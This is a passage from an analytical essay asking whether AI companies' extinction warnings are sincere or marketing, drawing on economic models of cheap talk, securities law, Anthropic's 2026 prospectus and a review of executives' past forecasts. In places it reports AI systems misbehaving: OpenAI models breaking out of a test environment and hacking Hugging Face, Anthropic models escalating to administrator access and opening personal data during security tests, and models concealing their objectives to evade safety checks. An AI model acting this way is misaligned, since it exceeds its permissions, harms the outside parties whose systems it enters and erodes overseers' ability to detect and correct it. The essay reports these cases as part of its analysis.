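The charge that warnings are also sales talk is more plausible when they concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with Anthropic's paid services. In July 2026, 25 companies published a letter supporting these models, but Anthropic did not sign it. After several days of accusations that Anthropic was quietly lobbying for restrictions, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except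 Anthropic*. A company could want expensive conditions on its rivals without wanting a ban, and Amodei does favour rules for the specific risks of open models.

Google, OpenAI and Meta fought California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Their opposition counts against the theory that companies warn of danger in order to get regulation. Anthropic's support for a later California law fits that theory better, although Amodei said the law had a threshold to protect startups, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Dismissing AI safety as a commercial tactic is also convenient for those who want development to go faster, as Albergotti noted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025).

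### Attention to present harms

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies are doing something new by talking about future dangers so terrible that present ones look small. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. American cigarette executives, by contrast, decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

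His evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act to address problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

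This is suggestive, but politicians were also reacting to ChatGPT, and companies could lobby against the Act, as OpenAI did, without frightening anyone. The comparison with tobacco also supports the opposing view. Cigarette companies played down the danger because admitting it would have driven away customers and invited regulation, and Kayser-Bril says that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. If other dangerous industries found denial more profitable, AI executives who do the opposite may really be worried. Swoboda and colleagues add that alarming the public and politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

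Others share Kayser-Bril's broader complaint. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that AI companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like the whim of an unpredictable creature. Their criticism is fair, but the incident also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

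Researchers can test directly whether extinction talk distracts the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

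The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

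The strongest support for the distraction theory came from the second study, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. The third study, with 4,800 Americans, asked about impact again and found a 0.11-point difference in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Its participants thought immediate harms were considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

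Hoes and Gilardi's test of five headlines on one day can't reproduce years of news coverage, and it didn't include politicians, who are Kayser-Bril's main concern. Although voters can worry about two things at once, a parliament has limited time for debate. In California, though, current problems did get laws. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophe.

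### Timing, audience and cost

A sincere warning and a sales pitch can use the same words, but they should differ in who makes them, when, and what the speaker is willing to lose.

| | If the warnings are sincere | If the warnings are sales talk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | They begin before there is money at stake and grow after alarming evidence | They grow when a company needs investors or faces regulation |
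| Audience | They are at least as strong in private, and people with nothing to sell agree | They are stronger in public and come mostly from people with something to sell |
| Cost | They continue when they hurt the speaker | They stop when they hurt the speaker |

The timing of the warnings only partly fits the theory that they are sales talk. Musk and Altman were warning about AI by 2014 and early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman's tone was softening by November 2023, when he said in an interview that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. If the warnings were sales talk, his tone should have sharpened, because OpenAI still had billions of dollars to raise. June 2026 fits the theory better, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings became sharper just as both companies filed to go public.

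Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the companies' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. This differs from Ng's theory that fear excites investors, because Marcus thinks the talk is meant to calm an angry public. By then AI was also doing more of the companies' own programming, so they had new evidence to worry about. The early warnings look sincere on this test, while the later ones could be either sincere or marketing.

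In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the leaders of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction from AI. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and their shares had done extremely well since ChatGPT came out. If talk of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have joined in.

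Musk was the only one who explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had grown in value by about 700% in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book that Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. He apparently expected the warnings to lead to regulation that Facebook didn't want.

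The sales theory could still fit Lovely's survey, because giant companies with large profits don't need to impress venture investors, so warnings may help only companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the many professors who signed the 2023 statement had no AI company to promote. Two consistent accounts of what people say in private also count against the theory, though both are hearsay. An employee at one leading company told Lovely, after discussing it privately with "basically everyone relevant", that the concern was usually genuine. Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic, saying that executives express more fear in private than they do to the press, whereas in an advertising campaign they would express more fear to the press.

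Some people in the AI business didn't think that fear of AI was helping them. By March 2026, several AI chief executives had privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI. In April, Chris Lehane of OpenAI warned that careless talk about AI has "consequences", as Angelo reported. In August, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was fuelling the public's dislike of AI, which was making business difficult and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei instead blamed a "crisis of trust", and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

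A warning that hurts the industry could still benefit the company that makes it. Suppose one company's warnings cost AI developers $10 billion in delayed data centres, but win it $3 billion of business from customers who decide it is the careful one. If the company bears a fifth of the cost, it loses $2 billion and comes out $1 billion ahead. Its rivals would have good reason to complain, as Altman did about Mythos.

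Actions that set a company back are better evidence that its warnings are sincere than words are. The executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 didn't stop developing AI, and the pauses that companies proposed in June 2026 depend on their competitors stopping too. But OpenAI suspended parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold when Kahn wrote about it in August. The company had just had an embarrassing accident, so it may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

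On balance, sincerity explains the extinction warnings better than salesmanship does. Most of the industry avoids such warnings, some of the people who give them began early, and the speakers seem at least as worried in private. Salesmanship better explains some of the warnings about jobs and cybersecurity, where a frightened listener has an obvious reason to become a customer.

### Warnings that end in reassurance

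A warning can be sincere, help the company and still be too reassuring. Amodei has argued that a careful company should build the most powerful AI first, with strong protections, so that a more reckless rival doesn't. Axios mentioned alongside this argument that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. Listeners hear both that AI is very dangerous and that the speaker should have the money to build it.

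This argument holds only if the danger is real, somebody else is likely to build the technology anyway, the company is more careful than they are, and its presence doesn't speed up the race too much. The last three claims are favourable to the company, and outsiders can't easily check them.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe would be 15% if a careful company stayed out of the race. If it joins and wins, its precautions reduce the chance to 10%. But it also makes everyone else hurry, so if it joins and loses, the chance is 24%. If it's equally likely to win or lose, the overall risk is:

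0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 24% = 17%

The company could truthfully tell the public that AI might kill everyone and that the world will be safer if the company wins, and still have increased the danger by joining the race. If the risk after losing were 18%, for instance, the overall risk would be 14%, and the company would have been right to join. To judge that decision, the public needs to know how much the company is speeding up the race, and the company has little reason to dwell on that.

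Other leaders reach the same conclusion. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has called AI an existential risk but also wrote that the mere possibility of much greater human wealth "demands that we pursue it". In June 2026 OpenAI compared AI to electricity and cars, which became safer as society developed things like seatbelts and speed limits. But engineers could learn from decades of crashes, which would be impossible after an extinction.

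The computer scientist Cal Newport wants AI companies to stop what he calls "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* asks them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, explain what their products are good for and say that they don't intend to cause existential damage. This would be sensible if the danger were imaginary, but if it's real, following his advice would make the public account of AI rosier than it is now.

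It would be more useful for companies to keep warning of the danger and be franker about their own part in it. Evan Hubinger did this in September 2026 when he admitted that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to help the company sell anything.

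## Unverifiable talk compared with statements that carry legal liability

When an AI executive describes the company's safeguards, listeners usually can't check the description, and the executive faces no penalty for making it sound a bit better than it should. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. Listeners can learn a limited amount from it, even when the speaker has something to sell. They can learn different things from a share prospectus, because investors can sue over what it contains.

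### How much an interested speaker can reveal

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. A speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 that a listener doesn't, such as how reliable a company's safeguards are, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The listener initially considers every value equally likely, hears what the speaker says, and then makes the most accurate estimate possible. The speaker wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high, and the listener knows this. The speaker doesn't want it much higher than that, perhaps because customers who expect perfection will be furious when something breaks.

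An exact number wouldn't be credible. If the listener believed the number, the speaker would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. Once the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add 0.2, and this would go on until the listener could learn nothing from the numbers.

But a vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the speaker says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A listener who believes the speaker will estimate 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3", the midpoints of the two ranges. The speaker picks the statement that produces the estimate closer to the one they want.

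| Truth | Estimate the speaker wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | What the speaker says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 | "Below 0.3" |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Above 0.3" |

A speaker whose safeguards rate 0.2 would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only lie on offer is a big one, so they admit the bad news. At exactly 0.3 the speaker wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so they don't care which message they send. That is why the cutoff has to be at 0.3. For a speaker with a bias of *b*, the cutoff *x* has to satisfy:

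x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

The cutoff falls as the bias grows, and reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. Suppose the bias is 0.25 and the speaker and listener try a cutoff of 0.2. The listener's estimates would be 0.1 and 0.6. A speaker at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.45, which is much closer to 0.6, so speakers just below the cutoff would claim to be above it. They would do the same at any other cutoff, and with any larger bias. So when the bias is 0.25 or more, the listener should ignore the speaker and stick with 0.5. The speaker can be more precise when the bias is smaller. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two credible messages, while a bias of 0.05 allows three.

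In the two-message example, bad news is more precise than good news because "below 0.3" covers less than a third of the possibilities, while "above 0.3" covers everything from mediocre to perfect. If AI companies resemble this speaker, an admission that safeguards are poor is more informative than an assurance that they are good.

The listener's estimates are also correct on average. They estimate 0.15 about 30% of the time and 0.65 about 70% of the time, which averages out at 0.5. So the speaker's bias makes the public account vague, but it doesn't make the listener too optimistic on average. The speaker would do better if they could commit to telling the exact truth. The listener's estimate would then always be 0.1 below what the speaker wanted, whereas with cheap talk it typically misses by about 0.2. An honest company could therefore benefit from a law that punished it for lying.

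AI developers' incentives alone aren't enough to mislead the public, because sensible listeners who understand those incentives will make allowances. A rosy picture misleads only listeners who underestimate the speaker's bias or fail to correct for it. It is quite possible that people underestimate the bias in talk about AI, since an executive may want to sound reassuring to a senator and formidable to an investor, and the public may not know which way to correct.

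### Talking to two audiences at once

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons extended the model to a speaker with two audiences. They found that a second audience can make the speaker either more honest or less honest.

Suppose a company knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. If investors believe the model is powerful, the company gains $3 billion, but if regulators believe it, they delay the company's next model. The delay costs the company only $1 billion if the new model is powerful, because it can sell that model in the meantime, and $5 billion if the new model is weak, because it has little to sell.

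| The model is really | Gain from investors if the company says "powerful" | Loss from regulators | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion gain |
| Weak | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion loss |

In private, the company would always tell investors that its model was powerful and always tell regulators that it wasn't, so neither audience would learn anything. But if the company had to make one statement to both, it would say "powerful" only when that was true, and both audiences could believe it.

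The result depends on the numbers. If the delay cost $2 billion either way, the company would always say "powerful" in public, and nobody would learn anything from it. A second audience can also silence a speaker who would have been honest with the first audience alone. For example, a company might tell a regulator about a flaw in its safeguards if the regulator would help fix it, but keep quiet if its customers were listening. This is a reason to let companies report some safety problems confidentially.

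Executives' remarks about AI usually reach investors, workers and governments together, so this model gives some reason to take their claims about AI's power seriously. It gives much less reason to believe their claims about safeguards, because none of these audiences punishes a company for saying its models are under control.

### Listeners who trust too much

Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) studied how investors respond to stock analysts, who tend to be too positive about the shares they cover, especially when the analyst's own bank is selling them. They looked at trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts published recommendations, and used the size of each trade to separate large investors from small ones.

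Large investors discounted analysts' recommendations. They bought after "strong buy", did nothing in particular after "buy" and sold after "hold", and they discounted even more when the analyst had a conflict of interest. Small investors took the recommendations literally. They bought after both "buy" and "strong buy", did nothing after "hold" and made no extra allowance for conflicts of interest.

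Laboratory evidence points the same way. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang (2006) had people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game for money. Listeners relied on the messages more than theory predicts, but speakers also told the truth more often than predicted. A little extra trust is more reasonable if speakers are a little more honest than their incentives suggest.

An obvious remedy is to make speakers disclose their conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who could look more closely. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimates were accurate and others when they were high.

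Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and advisers with a hidden reason to aim high suggested about $20. When the estimators knew about this conflict of interest, the advisers suggested about $24. The estimators discounted this advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than when they did not know about the conflict. Some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and others may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

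Disclosure can also reduce conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could turn down a conflict, they were more likely to turn it down if they had to disclose it. An AI executive can't easily turn down a financial stake in the company, since it usually comes with the job.

These experiments did not test judgments about AI safety, and estimating the value of a jar of coins is much easier than judging how well a frontier developer's safeguards work. People who hear that an AI executive owns a lot of shares know they should discount the executive's claims, but they have very little idea by how much.

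### What a company must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus, in which the company must explain what makes its shares risky under the heading "risk factors". The SEC's rules call for a concise discussion and discourage warnings that could apply to any company. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a short summary.

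Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important false statement in a prospectus without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. If an investor buys shares at $83 in an offering and the price falls to $50 when the truth comes out, the investor can sue for the $33 per share. The company's main defence is that something else caused the fall. Its directors, and the banks that sell the shares, can also defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a strong reason to do so.

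A company also runs a greater risk of being sued by investors if it leaves a known danger out of a prospectus than if it leaves it out of a speech. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court noted that its bar on suits over pure omissions doesn't extend to section 11, which covers a failure to disclose what the rules require.

Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. The Supreme Court decided in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company doesn't violate Section 11 of the Securities Act just because an opinion it sincerely held turned out to be wrong. But it can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if the statement was misleading because it left out facts about the opinion's basis. If a company wrote, "We believe our safeguards are adequate," after its engineers had warned that they weren't, investors would have a much better case than if the company had been honestly mistaken.

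Describing something as a possibility after it has happened can also mislead. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2024.

### Puffery and false claims about AI

Companies can still make vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, without being held liable, because courts assume that no reasonable investor relies on them. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to obeying the rules, because they were too general to mislead investors.

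An AI company that says it is "deeply committed to safety" is probably safe from a lawsuit over that statement. It faces serious legal risk if it says its model refused every request for help with a biological weapon in 500 tests when the model actually complied with 12 of them. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague reassurance, even though a specific claim would be more useful to listeners. Such reassurance, known as puffery, is harmless only if people ignore it, and small investors apparently don't ignore the enthusiasm of analysts with conflicts of interest.

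American agencies have taken action against companies for exaggerating what their AI does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. That September the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer advertising, accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by describing the app as automated when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the purchases by hand.

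These cases concern facts that an investigator could check at the time, such as whether a program was doing the work. An executive's prediction that AI will cure most diseases within ten years can't be checked when it is made, so the law offers little protection against the predictions that matter most for public expectations of transformative AI.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages were about risk. SpaceX used 38 pages out of more than 250. According to Mills, Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which listed in 2012 as Facebook. Reading Anthropic's at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half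 hours.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic added that the danger is greatest if people misuse such systems, turn them into weapons or let them operate with a lot of autonomy.

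In other, more specific passages, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills recounts, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight.

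The company also called its safeguards "incomplete" and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A lawyer would want this sort of wording after the Facebook case, because the company is admitting that the problem has already occurred.

In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) describes a less familiar risk, that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, because Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

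Anthropic also warned investors about the risks of its own candour. It said that statements by its executives, along with its policy positions, "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Stanciuc reports that the possible consequences the company listed include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. The company still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. It also warned that people could use its public statements about AI risk against it in court, and the nonprofits that sued in November soon did so.

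A prospectus can also change quickly. In early November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, noted the amendment in *AI #193* and found it very frightening to see in such a document.

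### Did the filing play the danger down?

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and other staff publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that Anthropic had long been able to discuss extinction with unusually few consequences for itself, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign an account of it.

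Mowshowitz was unimpressed by what they signed. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". In his view, the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also said in *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company's messages to investors differed from its other rhetoric.

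The sentence about existential risk supports him. It has 36 words of attribution and conditions before it mentions what AI might do to humanity. Evan Hubinger's posts in September were much blunter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A reader of the existential risk sentence would learn that some people at Anthropic were concerned, but not how likely Amodei thought that outcome was.

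On the other hand, 93 pages of warnings don't seem like an attempt to play something down. Lawyers have a strong reason to include every danger they can think of. Suppose there's a one in a thousand chance that a particular accident happens and that investors then win $5 billion because the company hadn't warned them about it. Leaving out the warning has an expected cost of $5 million, while writing it takes a lawyer an afternoon. A company might therefore warn about something that none of its executives expects to happen.

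Those two explanations are more compatible than they seem. A lawyer wants a sentence that covers an accident if one happens and that nobody can prove false if none does. "Concerns have been raised" works because it is true as long as somebody has raised a concern. The threat of lawsuits encourages a company to mention every danger but gives it little reason to say which ones its leaders seriously worry about.

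Extinction is also an unusual risk for an investor, because if AI kills everyone, government bonds and cash will be as worthless as Anthropic's shares. An investor choosing between them can ignore that possibility, so warning about it probably does little to lower the share price. A warning that a rival has a better model would lower it much more. When shares went on sale in November, neither the filing nor a public statement accusing Anthropic of recklessness, released the day before, deterred buyers. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), whose organisation led the statement, describe it in *AISN #86*.

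The general warning about extinction is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, and their personal estimates are probably better. The specific admissions are more informative because they describe events that investigators could check and that make the company look bad. But Anthropic had already told the public about break-ins of this kind, so fear of lawsuits wasn't why it disclosed them.

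Anthropic's prospectus gives little support to the idea that the company hides the danger from the public while disclosing it to investors. If it did, the prospectus should have been much grimmer than the company's speeches. Anthropic was milder about extinction in the prospectus than in its speeches, and roughly as frank about safeguards as Hubinger had been when he admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

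The filing's hopeful passages also contained legal hedges. Anthropic wrote that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases within reach, and that it believed AI would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity had. Investors can sue over statements in the filing, but the words "could" and "we believe" make it very hard to sue over this forecast of transformative AI. The cover page also carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

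Liability can also make a company say less. Anthropic's (2026) website announcement the same day gave the stock exchange and ticker symbol, and most of the rest was legal notices, so people who would never read a prospectus learned almost nothing from it.

### Harms that shareholders don't pay for

Risk factors describe what could hurt investors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School complains that Anthropic covered catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to the company. He found a single passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills because of it.

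Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam, wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm its products do to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people, but Chakravorti says its reports describe effort more than results.

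Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic. He mentions a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm and a Kenyan worker traumatised by labelling toxic content. His source for the Kenyan case is about OpenAI's ChatGPT, so there would be little reason for that worker to appear in Anthropic's prospectus. But his main point is right. If a chatbot made a million people slightly worse at their jobs and none of them sued or cancelled a subscription, the company might have nothing to report to investors.

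### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Anthropic's lawyers may have warned about too much, but many other companies warn about very little. In *Unmitigated?*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They checked 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model made the initial classifications, and people reviewed each one.

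Of the 100 largest companies, 32% didn't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, give or take about eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The researchers compared this with the views of 272 experts on AI risk. Almost no company acknowledged several of the risks the experts considered most severe, such as developers neglecting safety as they race each other, or a few people gaining too much power by controlling advanced AI. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment.

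This looks like good evidence of a rosy picture by omission, but there are other explanations. A company may know about a risk and manage it well without publishing anything about it. Discrimination has also been illegal for decades, so a company's lawyers know how it could lead to a lawsuit, whereas hardly anyone has won damages over a misaligned model. An earlier study of American annual filings, which Saeri and colleagues cite, found that companies mostly discussed AI as a source of legal and competitive trouble.

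The law may also partly explain why these companies wrote so much less than Anthropic. Most of them went public long ago, so they mainly publish annual reports, where investors have less power to punish companies for leaving things out. Many are based outside the United States. AI may also actually be a minor concern for many of them.

The 15% figure excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that matter most here, because Saeri and colleagues chose companies by their stock market value in December 2025, when neither had listed. The figure describes developers that already had public shareholders, such as large technology companies, and we can't use it to judge whether developers that talk constantly about misalignment are franker than the rest.

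Saeri and colleagues think that companies should have to report on a standard set of AI risks, as many now do for climate change. They cite a study which found that when Britain made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms. The chance of losing control of an AI system is much harder to measure than emissions. Still, a company that had to publish its test results in a standard form couldn't choose between "above 0.3" and "below 0.3", and the public could compare its results with its competitors'.

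## How leaders' predictions compare with what happened

Optimism misleads people only if it goes beyond the facts, so the third premise depends partly on whether leaders' forecasts have come true. Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed, even if a company keeps its test results private. A fair test uses predictions with a definite outcome and a deadline, quotes them exactly, and distinguishes "AI will" from "AI may". The three kinds of claim also need separate tests, because someone can be right about how powerful AI will become and wrong about what it will do for patients.

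### AI-written code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. The first prediction's six-month limit was 10 September 2025.

If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. In January 2026, AI was writing only 25% to 40% of the code at other software companies, according to Kahn. A study in the journal Science, which Fortune (2026) described that month, put the share at about 29% for one common type of American code on the website GitHub.

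If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his prediction was closer to correct. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing roughly half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared software. Counting throwaway scripts would bring the share nearer to 90%. Amodei had recently said in an interview that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he added that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Many journalists reported his claim without this qualification.

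Anthropic's staff continued to give different numbers. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its programming tool Claude Code, put the company-wide share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Fortune that it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the most careful figure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code by May 2026. A footnote explains that the leaders' higher estimates included scripts and experiments, and that the 80% figure probably misses some of Claude's work. Even so, Anthropic may still have been below 90% fourteen months after Amodei predicted that reaching that level would take six months at most.

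That was a fairly small mistake. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected it to stay there was much further off. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and estimated that a sceptic would have given what actually happened roughly twice the probability he did. Redwood was more worried that he hadn't clearly admitted the miss.

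The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much work it saves. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says their productivity almost certainly rose by less than that. Someone who took "90% of the code" to mean "90% of a programmer's job" would have expected too much even if the forecast had come true on time.

### Mathematics

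In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize problems and might finish within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. DeepMind had not solved it by the end of July 2026. On 8 September, about two months after the date Hassabis had suggested, an internal OpenAI system solved the problem, as the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

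Sam Altman was more accurate. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code for a program that checks mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Altman's phrase was vague, though, and a much smaller discovery would have satisfied it.

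Independent experts had been much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks a few hundred specialists for numerical forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI then helped to solve two of these problems within three months. Things with a 10% chance do happen, so this one forecast doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

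In explaining their forecasts, experts who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. On this question, discounting the word of an executive with a stake in the outcome made people less accurate.

OpenAI hadn't foreseen its own success either. On 1 September it set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 copies running at once for about 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." A company that routinely exaggerated what its models could do would be less likely to be surprised by them.

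### The sceptics' record

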